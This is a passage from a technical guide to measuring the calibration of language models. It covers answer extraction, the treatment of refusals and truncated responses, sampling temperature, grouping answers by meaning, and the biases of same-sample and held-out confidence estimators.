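A separate prompt for mathematics requires a bare number or LaTeX string, so "x=10" becomes "10". If a response contains no numeric value, the extractor returns it unchanged. This is risky for algebra, where the correct answer may be "a+b" and the extractor might return the whole sentence containing it.

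A model doesn't always follow such rules, so the canonical answers still need matching. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle", which the place rule should already have made identical.

### How often extraction fails

In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. On questions with whole-number answers, their extraction rules recovered a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 runs (74.1%). They used these rules only to check their grader, a model that read the full responses, so the failed extractions did not affect their scores, though they would in a study that relied on the rules alone.

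Some extraction rules were more reliable than others. When a response was just the answer, or had it in `\boxed{}`, the verdict based on the rules differed from the grader's in 20 of 44,982 runs. When the rules took a number from an answer-like phrase or from the final line, the verdicts differed in 463 of 25,449 runs (1.8%), usually because the rule had picked up an intermediate number from a long derivation. These weaker rules supplied 46% of the extracted answers when the models reasoned at length and 26% when they did not, so the two settings also differ in their mix of extraction rules.

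Failure rates also vary between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 open models to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. On mathematics, pattern matching found no answer in over 60% of Llama-3 70B's responses and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. Pattern-based scoring put Llama-3 70B's accuracy 30.4 points lower than scoring by a model that read the whole response. Failed extraction accounted for 29.0 of those points, and mismatches between extracted and reference answers for the other 1.4.

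More capable models still make format errors. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics olympiad problems, light repair of the answer format raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and the open model GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Most extraction problems have smaller effects. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Changing the extractor moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points.

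Model extractors appear to do better, though researchers have checked them less thoroughly. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, reports an extraction accuracy of 98–99% on 100 sampled responses. GPT-4o checked all 100 and flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. Any error that GPT-4o missed in the remaining 85 would have gone unnoticed.

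### Rival answers and unfinished reasoning

The clear error in *LogicSkills* occurred when a response changed part of its answer midway and the extractor returned the earlier version. Many pattern-based extractors guard against this by taking the last match, as *ABCD* (2026) does for multiple-choice questions. This works for "It's 12. No, I forgot a box, so it's 15." but can fail on "The answer is 15, not 12", where the last number is the rejected one.

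When a response ends with "either Canberra or Sydney", it is better to record "None", as in *Humanity's Last Exam*, than to take the first name, because the response gives no single final answer. But an extractor should keep both values in "x = 2 or x = −2" when together they are the complete solution of an equation.

Some responses stop before they reach an answer because the software limits their length. Verma varied this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. Only 40.8% of responses had finished, so at least a tenth of all responses were marked correct despite hitting the limit. Some of these may have stated the answer early, and others may have contained the right number by chance.

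Reasoning models are especially prone to being cut off, because they can use up the whole output limit before they begin the answer. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), which tests how models make environmental decisions, reports that short limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unreadable. The researchers then let the models finish reasoning and extracted the chosen option with a separate call that had to return a fixed data format. With this change, between 96% and 100% of the responses from the affected models gave a usable answer.

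Discarding long or unfinished responses can bias confidence estimates based on sampling, because a model may reason longer when a question is hard. When Nakkiran and colleagues asked models for only the answer to a mathematics problem, some reasoned first anyway, so the researchers excluded any response to this prompt with more than 15 characters before the first line break. This keeps the response style uniform, but the remaining samples may come disproportionately from the times when the model could answer easily.

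### What to do with a missing answer

For accuracy, a missing answer needs only a verdict. Calibration also needs a confidence, and a response without an answer gives no obvious value for it. Researchers have handled the problem in several ways:

- **Leave it out.** *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes every response without an extractable answer, including refusals.
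- **Count it as wrong.** *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, keeps such responses in the total.
- **Give refusals their own class.** *Probing Memes in LLMs* uses the grading prompt that Wei and colleagues wrote for their short factual questions, which has a third verdict, "not attempted".
- **Count it as wrong at a confidence of 1.** The tests of Llama 2 paragraphs described earlier used this rule.
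- **Pick an answer at random.** *ABCD* does this, but it requires a fixed list of options.

Whether we exclude unreadable responses or count them as wrong hardly matters when they are rare. The chatbot study excluded only 71 of 102,048 responses. At the other extreme, Berriche and colleagues found a case in which Gemma-4, an open Google model, gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. Its accuracy is 100% if we exclude the rest and 0.2% if we count them as wrong.

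To see the effect on calibration, suppose a model leaves 20 of 100 questions unanswered, answers the other 80 with a stated confidence of 80%, and gets 60 of those 80 right.

| Treatment of the 20 missing answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% | 0.05 |
| Report them separately as "not attempted" | 75% of attempts, 60% of questions | 0.05 (attempts only) |
| Count them as wrong at confidence 0 | 60% | 0.04 |
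| Count them as wrong at confidence 1 | 60% | 0.24 |

Refusals are best put in a separate class, with their share reported next to the ECE. Giving them a confidence of 1 treats "I don't know" as a statement of certainty. If they get a confidence of 0 instead, a model that refused every question would have an ECE of zero. If refusals are left out and not reported, readers can't tell how many questions the model refused, and these may be the hard ones. Responses that hit the length limit are better rerun with a higher limit. If the extractor missed an answer that is in the text, the extractor needs fixing.

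With repeated samples, refusals can also change the top answer. Suppose 50 responses to the Australian question include 20 for "Canberra", 5 for "Sydney" and 25 refusals. If we discard the refusals, "Canberra" has a confidence of 20/25 = 0.8. If we keep each refusal as a separate answer, "Canberra" still leads, but its confidence drops to 20/50 = 0.4. If we group the refusals together, they become the top answer with a confidence of 0.5, and the question counts as wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues' prompt leaves refusals unchanged, so the result depends on whether the later matching step treats differently worded refusals as the same answer.

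## Grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing

After extraction, some of the canonical answers to a question still differ only in wording, like "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". We have to sort the answers into classes by meaning before we can count them.

Nakkiran and colleagues treat all the steps from a response to its class as a single *collapsing function*, B. It takes a question $x$ and a response $z$ and returns one answer class. The probability of class $k$, or $\pi_x(k)$, is again the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in the class. Since we can't list them all, we draw $n$ responses and count:

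$$\hat{\pi}_x(k) = \frac{\text{number of sampled responses in class } k}{n}.$$

Counting requires no access to token probabilities, so it also works for models that a company offers only through an interface.

B must take the question as an input because two strings can be the same answer to one question and different answers to another. "Washington" and "George Washington" match if we ask for the first US president, but not if we ask which state Seattle is in. B can also group answers badly, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model may be calibrated under one collapsing function and miscalibrated under another. An ECE computed from sampled answers therefore depends on both the model and the grouping rule.

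Some researchers weight each sampled response by its probability. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways to score a class, including plain counting. One of them adds up $p(z \mid x)^{1/|z|}$ over the responses in the class, where $|z|$ is the length in tokens, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The exponent keeps long responses from scoring low just for their length, but the result no longer estimates $\pi_x(k)$. If a one-token answer and a three-token answer both have probability 0.3, each sample of the first adds 0.30 to its class and each sample of the second adds 0.67. Counting was among the three most effective measures in the paper's tests, so there is little reason to prefer a more complicated score.

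### What the temperature changes

Sampling software has a setting called temperature, $T$, which changes the probabilities before the model draws each token:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, so the counts estimate the model's own distribution. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens, so we also need to switch it off to sample from the model's own distribution. If it kept only the first two of these three tokens, their probabilities would rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

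Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain that for a choice made in a single token, such as A, B, C or D, raising the temperature always spreads the probability more evenly and never changes the ranking. They also show that longer text can behave differently, because the software applies the temperature to each token separately. In their toy model of two-token texts, raising the temperature makes the outputs less varied over part of the range.

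Something similar can happen to the confidence in an answer. Suppose we ask a model which city Jimi Hendrix was born in. The correct answer is Seattle. The model's first token is "Tacoma" with probability 0.4, "Seattle" with probability 0.3, and "It's" with probability 0.3. When the first token is "It's", the answer is always "It's Seattle".

| Temperature | Tacoma | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
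| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

At a temperature of 0.25, the top answer is Tacoma, because a low temperature favors the most likely first token and Seattle's probability is split between two first tokens. As the temperature increases, confidence in the top answer falls from 0.61 to 0.53 and then rises to 0.63. Temperature can therefore change accuracy as well as confidence.

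Lamb and colleagues tested whether a better temperature improves calibration. They drew ten responses per question from three small instruct models and compared temperatures of 0.5 and 1, both common in earlier work, with one tuned on separate questions. For counted classes, the tuned temperatures ran from 1.09 to 2.41. All of them flatten the distribution, which is the usual correction for overconfidence. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen-2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.155 at its tuned temperature, compared with 0.319 and 0.487 at the two fixed ones. (This error is an ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers.)

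Tuning made calibration somewhat worse on SQuAD, where the model reads a passage that contains the answer. The three models were already well calibrated there and right about 95% of the time. More flexible corrections did worse overall than a single temperature. One learns a separate temperature for each token position, and Lamb and colleagues argue that it fits filler words at the expense of the answer.

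A tuned temperature is a correction to the model, so the choice of temperature depends on what we want to know. We should sample at a temperature of 1, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, to find out whether the model itself is calibrated. If we want to know whether corrected confidences are reliable, we should tune the temperature on one set of questions and measure the calibration error on another. We should report the temperature with the result in both cases.

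### Ways to group the answers

*Exact match*, the method that takes the least computation, puts two answers in the same class only if their canonical strings are identical. It works well when extraction has already reduced every answer to a number, but less well for names and phrases. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same thing but have few characters in common.

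*Two-way entailment* groups two answers if each implies the other, given the question. It uses a natural language inference model, a fairly small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Both directions are necessary because a specific answer implies a vague one. "Seattle" implies "a city in Washington", but "a city in Washington" could be Tacoma. However, this test may separate acceptable answers that differ in detail. For example, it separates "August 1, 1990" from "1990" even if the question only asks for the year, because "1990" does not imply the full date.

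Kuhn and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 to compute *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely a model's probability is spread over answer classes:

$$H = -\sum_k \pi_x(k)\,\ln \pi_x(k).$$

The entropy is zero if every response has the same meaning, and it grows as the responses disagree more. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues also computed it from counts alone in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Both papers used it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Measuring calibration for the top answer uses the same grouping step but needs only the largest $\pi_x(k)$.

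An *equivalence judge* is usually a general language model. Nakkiran and colleagues give Qwen3-14B the question and two responses, ask whether the responses agree on the answer, and accept only "Yes" or "No". Unlike an entailment model, the judge can consider the question, so it can treat "1990" and "August 1, 1990" as the same answer when the question is about a year.

Another option is to give a model the whole list of answers in one prompt and ask for a class label for each. This takes one call per question and gives every answer exactly one class, as long as code checks that the model hasn't skipped or repeated any. However, the model has to keep track of the entire list at once, and one wrong label for a common string can put many samples in the wrong class.

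Liang and colleagues also mention converting each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how close two lists are. This requires a cutoff for "close enough", and different cities like Seattle and Tacoma may have close embeddings because people write about them in similar ways.

Pairwise methods can be expensive. Fifty responses make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and two-way entailment needs two judgments for each. Nakkiran and colleagues evaluate up to 10,000 questions per dataset, so comparing every pair could take 12.25 million judgments for each model tested. Two shortcuts reduce this greatly:

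- **Remove duplicates first.** If the 50 responses contain only three distinct strings, there are three pairs to judge.
- **Compare each response with one representative per class.** The first response starts a class. Each later response joins the first class whose representative it matches, or starts a new one. With three classes, this takes at most 144 comparisons.

The second shortcut saves nothing when all 50 responses mean different things, because every response then becomes a representative. Lamb and colleagues found that the comparisons took little compute relative to generating the responses, but they sampled only ten responses per question and used a small entailment model. A judge with 14 billion parameters may be larger than the model under test.

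### Ten samples, three results

Suppose we ask the Hendrix question ten times and get three responses of "Seattle", three of "Seattle, WA" and four of "Tacoma". The result depends on how we group them:

| Grouping | Largest class | Confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "Tacoma" (4) | 0.4 | Wrong |
| Same city | "Seattle", "Seattle, WA" (6) | 0.6 | Right |
| A judge that merges both cities | All responses (10) | 1.0 | Depends on which response we grade |

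Exact match splits the Seattle answers into separate groups, so a wrong answer becomes the most common, with a confidence of 0.4. Grouping the Seattle answers together makes the correct answer the most common, with a confidence of 0.6, and lowers semantic entropy from 1.09 to 0.67.

The third judge may have reasoned that the two cities are in the same metropolitan area. It put all the answers in one class, which has a confidence of 1.0 but no single answer to grade. If we grade the most common string, "Tacoma", the answer is wrong. Lamb and colleagues instead draw up to four random responses from the top class and count the question as right if any is correct. Here, 209 of the 210 possible sets of four contain a Seattle answer, so the question would almost certainly count as right, at a confidence of 1.0.

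In general, missed matches lower the confidence and false matches raise it. A calibrated model therefore tends to look underconfident when the judge is too strict and overconfident when the judge is too lenient. The exception is when a missed match changes the top answer, as it does here, because that also changes the accuracy.

### When the verdicts contradict each other

A collapsing function puts every response in exactly one class. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) includes the same requirement in its definition of semantic entropy, where meanings divide all possible responses into groups that don't overlap. Exact match always meets this requirement because it is *transitive*, meaning that if string A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The decisions of a judge that compares two responses at a time are not guaranteed to be transitive.

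Suppose the ten responses are four of "Seattle", two of "the Seattle area" and four of "Tacoma". A judge might accept "Seattle" and "the Seattle area" as the same answer. It might also accept "the Seattle area" and "Tacoma", because Tacoma lies in that area, but reject "Seattle" and "Tacoma". Each verdict is defensible, yet no set of classes agrees with all three. If we compare each response with one representative per class, the order of the responses decides the result:

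| First response | Classes | Top answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" | Seattle 6, Tacoma 4 | Seattle, 0.6 |
| "Tacoma" | Tacoma 6, Seattle 4 | Tacoma, 0.6 |
| "the Seattle area" | One class of 10 | Unclear, 1.0 |

The samples arrive in random order, so the first two outcomes each have a 40% chance and the third has 20%. Two evaluators with the same ten responses and the same judge could report opposite grades.

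Even if we compare every pair of responses, we still need a rule for turning the verdicts into classes. If one match is enough to join two classes, "the Seattle area" links all the responses into one class, and the confidence is 1.0 in any order. If a response must match every member of a class, Seattle and Tacoma stay apart, but "the Seattle area" could still join either.

The order of the two responses within a prompt can also matter. Two-way entailment avoids this because it checks both directions. We can ask an equivalence judge twice, swapping the responses the second time, and require "Yes" both times, but this doubles the number of judge calls. To check the effect of sample order, we can shuffle the samples, repeat the grouping, and report how often the top answer changes.

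### How fine the classes should be

The judge that merged Seattle and Tacoma was wrong because the question asked for a city. If it had asked for Hendrix's home state, the two answers would agree and a confidence of 1.0 would be correct. The question sets the right level of detail, or grain, so a judge that sees only the two responses can't determine it.

How finely we group answers can also determine whether a model looks calibrated. Suppose that on each of 100 questions about birthplaces, six of ten samples name one city and four name another city in the same state. The first city is correct on 60 questions, and the state is correct on 80. If we group by city, the confidence is 0.6 and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero. If we group by state, the confidence is 1.0 and the accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is 0.20. Both measurements are valid, but the first is of the model's calibration on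 cities and the second is of its calibration on states.

Grouping and grading need to use the same level of detail. Nakkiran and colleagues define accuracy by also applying B to the reference answer and checking whether it falls in the same class as the model's top answer. Suppose instead that the judge treats different cities as different answers, while the grader accepts any city in the right state. A model that gives Seattle in six samples and Tacoma in four would then have a confidence of 0.6, even though the grader would accept all ten samples. The model would look underconfident only because the two steps used different rules.

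Dates often cause this mismatch. Lamb and colleagues convert every date to year-month-day format before grouping. When grading, they accept any date in the right year if the reference answer is only a year, and they check the month and day only if the reference gives them.

### How often the grouping is wrong

Lamb and colleagues also checked their entailment-based classes directly. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, sampled ten responses to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had Claude 4.5 look for classes that contained more than one meaning and for responses with the same meaning that were in different classes. People then reviewed Claude's judgments. The grouping was correct 94% of the time.

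This result is encouraging for short factual answers, but the evidence is limited. With 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 88% to 97%. The reviewers also started from Claude's verdicts, which makes it easier to overlook an error that Claude missed.

Most of the errors were refusals and other empty responses that the entailment model put in separate classes because their wording differed. As in the earlier Canberra example, an answer can then form the largest class even though there are more refusals in total. It is safer to detect refusals before grouping and use a rule to put them all in one class.

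Lamb and colleagues report that standard entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty" and tend to match dates that are close but different, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". The researchers convert number words to digits before grouping, so the 94% applies to a pipeline that already handles these cases.

A low error rate per pair doesn't guarantee good classes. Suppose 50 responses divide evenly between two cities, and a judge wrongly matches 1% of the pairs that should be separate, at random. There are 25 × 25 = 625 such pairs. If one match is enough to join two classes, the chance that the cities stay in separate classes is 0.99⁶²⁵, or about 0.2%, so the confidence is almost always 1.0 when it should be 0.5. If we instead compare each response with one representative of each class, each response from the second city has only one chance to join the first city's class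 by mistake. An average of 0.25 responses then end up in the wrong class, which shifts the confidence by 0.005.

Real errors are less random than the calculation assumes, because a judge that confuses two strings once will probably do so again. Even so, the calculation is a good reason to remove duplicates first and to avoid any rule that joins two classes based on a single match. It also means that a judge's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule that turns its verdicts into classes.

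### Answers the samples miss

Grouping can only sort answers that appear in the samples. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples and an 8% chance of not appearing in 50. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) defines the *missing mass* as the probability that one more sample would give an answer not seen so far.

We can estimate the missing mass without knowing the unseen answers. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of samples whose class appears exactly once:

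$$\text{estimated missing mass} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of classes with a single member. If many answers have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed, a parallel that *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) draws.

Suppose ten responses to the Hendrix question give Seattle six times, Tacoma twice, and Spokane and Olympia once each. Two classes appear only once, so $f_1 = 2$ and the estimated missing mass is 2/10 = 0.2. The samples therefore cover about 80% of the model's distribution, and dividing the four observed classes by 0.8 gives an estimate of about five classes in total.

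Unseen answers affect entropy more than they affect the top answer's confidence. Entropy computed from counts is usually too low because it leaves out the missing classes. One correction changes the entropy formula, partly by multiplying each class's share by the estimated coverage, here 0.8. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines this kind of estimate with a measure of response similarity and finds the largest gains with very few samples.

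For top-answer calibration, the same multiplication would usually be a mistake. It would lower Seattle's confidence from 0.60 to 0.48, but if we had picked Seattle in advance, its share of the samples would on average equal the model's probability of giving that answer, no matter how many other answers were missing. Picking the most common answer after seeing the samples introduces a bias, but that bias is a separate problem from missing answers.

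Missing answers inflate the confidence when researchers add up the probabilities of the sampled strings and rescale them to sum to 1. If the samples contain two strings with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the other 0.6 is on answers that never appeared, rescaling raises the top answer from 0.3 to 0.75. Researchers can avoid this error by counting how many samples give each answer instead.

The Good–Turing estimate is itself rough with few samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

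$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the true missing mass. At 95% probability, this is 0.74 for 50 samples, which rules out almost nothing, and 0.05 for 10,000. The typical error is much smaller than this worst case, but the estimate for a single question still works better as a warning than as a measurement.

It can help to decide for each question when to stop sampling. If the first ten responses all agree, they may be enough, but if they include eight different answers, many more are needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* keeps drawing responses until its estimate of the entropy is good enough, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* estimates how fast the missing mass shrinks with each new sample.

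Grouping errors can distort the decision whether to draw more samples. If a judge fails to match five differently worded refusals among 50 responses, it creates five single-member classes and adds 0.1 to the estimated missing mass. An evaluator who then draws more samples will mostly collect more refusals, so the single-member classes are worth reading first.

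## Choosing the top answer and estimating its confidence from samples

After sorting the responses into classes, we can take the largest class as the top answer and its share of the responses as the confidence. Wei et al. and Nakkiran et al. both do this. This estimate tends to be too high because the largest class in a small sample is often the largest partly by chance. Wang et al. compare it with an alternative that measures the top answer's share in a fresh set of responses.

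Both estimates aim at the probability that the model gives its most likely answer, $c^* = \max_k \pi(k)$, which unlimited sampling would reveal exactly. The *same-sample* estimator picks the most common class in a block $N$ of $n$ responses and reports its share of that block:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{same}} = \max_k \hat{\pi}_N(k).$$

The *held-out* estimator picks the most common class in block $N$, written $\hat{z}_N$, and reports its share of a separate block $E$ of $m$ responses:

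$$\hat{c}_{\text{held}} = \hat{\pi}_E(\hat{z}_N).$$

Suppose the first 25 responses to the Hendrix question contain 14 for Seattle and 11 for Tacoma, and the next 25 contain 12 for Seattle and 13 for Tacoma. Seattle's same-sample confidence on all 50 is 26/50 = 0.52. The held-out estimator picks Seattle from the first 25 and uses the rest to estimate its confidence as 12/25 = 0.48. If we swap the blocks, it picks Tacoma, with a confidence of 11/25 = 0.44. To reduce this dependence on the split, Wang and colleagues average the held-out confidence over ten random splits. Different splits can still pick different answers, so an evaluator should decide in advance which answer to grade.

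Two classes can also tie for the lead within a block. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) breaks such ties alphabetically, without looking at the reference answer. Counting a question as right whenever either tied answer is right would inflate accuracy.

### Why one estimate is too high and the other too low

In any block of responses, the largest share is at least as large as the share of the model's true top class. That class has an average share of $c^*$, so the average of the largest share can't be lower:

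$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k \hat{\pi}_N(k)\bigr] \;\ge\; \max_k \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{\pi}_N(k)\bigr] = c^*.$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions such as the maximum. The two sides are equal only if no other class can outnumber the true top class in the sample. With a single response, the same-sample confidence is 1 whatever the model's distribution. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

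The held-out estimator avoids the winner's curse because the luck that made a class win in block $N$ doesn't carry over to block $E$. For whichever class it picks, the average share in block $E$ is that class's true probability. But it sometimes picks the wrong class, and every other class has a probability of at most $c^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_{\text{held}}] = \sum_k \Pr(\hat{z}_N = k)\,\pi(k) \;\le\; c^*.$$

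"Wrong" here means only that the class isn't the model's most likely answer. It may well be the correct one.

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and we pick the more frequent answer in ten responses. The average same-sample confidence is 0.647, which is 0.047 too high. If we break ties at random, we pick the less likely answer 27% of the time, so the average held-out confidence is 0.6 − 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.547, which is 0.053 too low.

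A better formula can't remove the bias entirely. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) studied both estimators for choosing the best of several noisy quantities, such as the click rates of competing advertisements. For many families of distributions, no estimator of the largest mean is unbiased in every case. The argument also applies to answer classes. The average value of any estimate from a fixed number of responses changes smoothly with the class probabilities, so it can't exactly match the largest probability, which has a kink where the top two classes are equally likely. With two possible answers, for example, the largest probability falls as one answer drops from 0.51 to 0.50, then rises again as that answer drops to 0.49.

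### A tie between two answers

The same-sample bias is largest when the leading answers are equally likely. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. In ten responses, an exact split of five to five happens only 25% of the time. In every other case one answer leads with a share of at least 0.6. For an even number of responses $n$, the average same-sample confidence is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_{\text{same}}] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2},$$

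which gives 0.623 for ten responses and 0.556 for 50. Even with 50 responses per question, the model looks surer than it is by more than five percentage points.

When two answers are equally likely, the held-out estimate is 0.5 on average, with any number of responses. Its only bias comes from picking a less likely answer, and in a tie neither answer is less likely. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the estimator often picks the less likely answer, but each such mistake lowers the expected confidence by only 0.04.

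### The standardized margin

Whether the samples identify the top answer depends on its lead over the runner-up and on the number of responses. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a *standardized margin*:

$$\tilde{m} = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{p/n}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two highest class probabilities, $p$ is their sum, and $n$ is the number of responses used to pick the winner. The denominator is roughly the sampling noise in the observed lead. For the answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the standardized margin is 0.2/√0.1 = 0.63 with ten responses and 1.41 with 50.

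On close questions, the two biases are approximately

$$\text{overshoot} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}}\,\bigl[\varphi(\tilde{m}) - \tilde{m}\,\Phi(-\tilde{m})\bigr], \qquad \text{undershoot} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}}\;\tilde{m}\,\Phi(-\tilde{m}),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(-\tilde{m})$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-\tilde{m}$, which here approximates the chance of picking the runner-up. With 50 responses and only two possible answers, the formulas give:

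| Top two probabilities | Standardized margin | Same-sample overshoot | Held-out undershoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 0.64 and 0.36 | 1.98 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The held-out estimate has the smaller bias up to a standardized margin of about 0.61, beyond which the same-sample estimate does, though both biases soon become negligible as the margin grows.

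Wang and colleagues prove three main results about these estimators. First, as the number of responses n grows, both biases shrink to zero, and so does the difference between either estimator's ECE and the *unlimited-sample ECE*, which uses the true top answer and its true probability. The biases shrink in proportion to 1/√n on close questions and exponentially on questions with a clear winner. Second, if the model is overconfident, the held-out ECE is lower than the same-sample ECE on close questions. Third, the held-out ECE is also closer to the unlimited-sample ECE if the model is overconfident by enough and every question has a standardized margin below 0.61.

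### Is the held-out estimate better?

A good estimator gives an ECE close to the one that unlimited samples would give. Wang and colleagues present the held-out estimator's lower ECE as an advantage, and it was no higher than the same-sample ECE for any of their 15 pairs of model and benchmark. But while a low ECE suggests that a model is well calibrated, it doesn't show that the estimator is accurate.

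Suppose both answers from the model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are wrong on every question. Accuracy is then zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence, which is 0.600 with unlimited samples. With ten responses to pick the winner, the same-sample ECE is 0.647 and the held-out ECE is 0.547, which is slightly further from the unlimited-sample value. This is consistent with the theorems, because the standardized margin is 0.63, just above the threshold. In Van Hasselt's simulation of 30 advertisements with click rates from 2% to 5%, even the least biased form of the held-out method had a larger bias than taking the maximum.

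The assumption of overconfidence also matters because the held-out estimator lowers the average confidence. This brings it closer to accuracy if the model is overconfident and moves it further away if the model is underconfident. A model that reasons step by step and gives the right answer most often, but only by a small margin, would therefore look worse by the held-out measure. The proof also replaces the ECE with average confidence minus accuracy, which is equal to the ECE only if no bin is underconfident. In the hundred-question example near the start, the ECE was 0.10 and the difference was 0.06.

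An estimate that is right on average can even produce a worse ECE. In the exact-tie example, if one of the two answers is correct on every question and the model's pick is right half the time, the model is perfectly calibrated and its unlimited-sample ECE is zero. The same-sample estimator with 50 responses gives an ECE of 0.056. If the held-out estimator picks on 25 responses and measures on the other 25, its average confidence is exactly 0.5, but the individual confidences scatter widely while accuracy stays at 50%. This scatter counts as miscalibration in the ECE, which rises to 0.081. Averaging over several splits removes part of the scatter. The theorems don't account for it because they assume that sampling noise rarely pushes a confidence into another bin, which is unrealistic for 25 responses and bins only 0.1 wide.

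For a single question, the held-out estimate is the better choice near a tie. For the ECE over a whole dataset, neither estimator is always better. Both can use the same stored responses, so reporting them together, as van Hasselt recommends, takes little extra work. If the two ECEs are close, the choice between them hardly matters. In Wang and colleagues' 15 comparisons, the two ECEs differed by 0.006 to 0.020.

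### The convergence test and the size of the gap

Wang and colleagues tested their theory with five commercial models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues' set of short factual questions) and PopQA, which asks about obscure people, places and things. They drew 50 responses per question, then recomputed the ECE from random subsets of 10, 20, 30 and 40. On all three benchmarks, the same-sample ECE fell and the held-out ECE rose as the number of responses grew, bringing the two closer together.

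The theory predicts this pattern for overconfident models. It is safe to assume that the models were overconfident on *Humanity's Last Exam*, because none was right more than 21% of the time, which limits how underconfident they could be, and every sampled ECE was above 0.4. The test can't show which estimator is closer to the unlimited-sample ECE, because that value is unknown. Drawing a thousand responses to each of a few hundred questions would approximate it well.

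The theory also predicts that, on close questions, the gap between the two ECEs equals the sum of the overshoot and the undershoot, which simplifies to $\sqrt{p/n}\,\varphi(\tilde{m})$. Wang and colleagues checked this with $p = 1$ and $n = 50$ for questions with margins near the threshold of 0.61 and near a second value of about 1.4, where their theory stops counting a question as close.

| Standardized margin | Predicted gap | Measured gap on the three benchmarks |
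|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.047 | 0.053 to 0.055 |
| About 1.4 | 0.021 to 0.023 | 0.015 to 0.018 |

The predictions differ from the measurements by 11% to 27%, with no constants fitted to the data. In theory, the gap should fall as $n^{-0.5}$ on close questions, and it fell at about that rate, with fitted exponents between −0.56 and −0.58. At the fitted rates, halving the gap takes between three and four times as many responses.

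The agreement is weaker once we account for the sample counts. The same-sample estimator used all 50 responses, while the held-out estimator picked the answer on 25 and measured its share on the other 25. The comparison is fair in that both used 50 responses in total, but the theorems assume that both pick the answer from the same $n$ responses. With the actual counts, the formulas predict a gap of 0.023 + 0.029 = 0.052 at the lower margin, which is closer to the measurements. At the higher margin, the predicted gap rises to about 0.037, twice what Wang and colleagues measured. They attribute the remaining errors to smaller terms that their formula omits. Another likely cause is that the true margins are unknown, so they sorted questions by margins estimated from the same responses. The experiment supports the directions and rough size of the two biases, but not the exact formula.

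### The most common answer or a single response?

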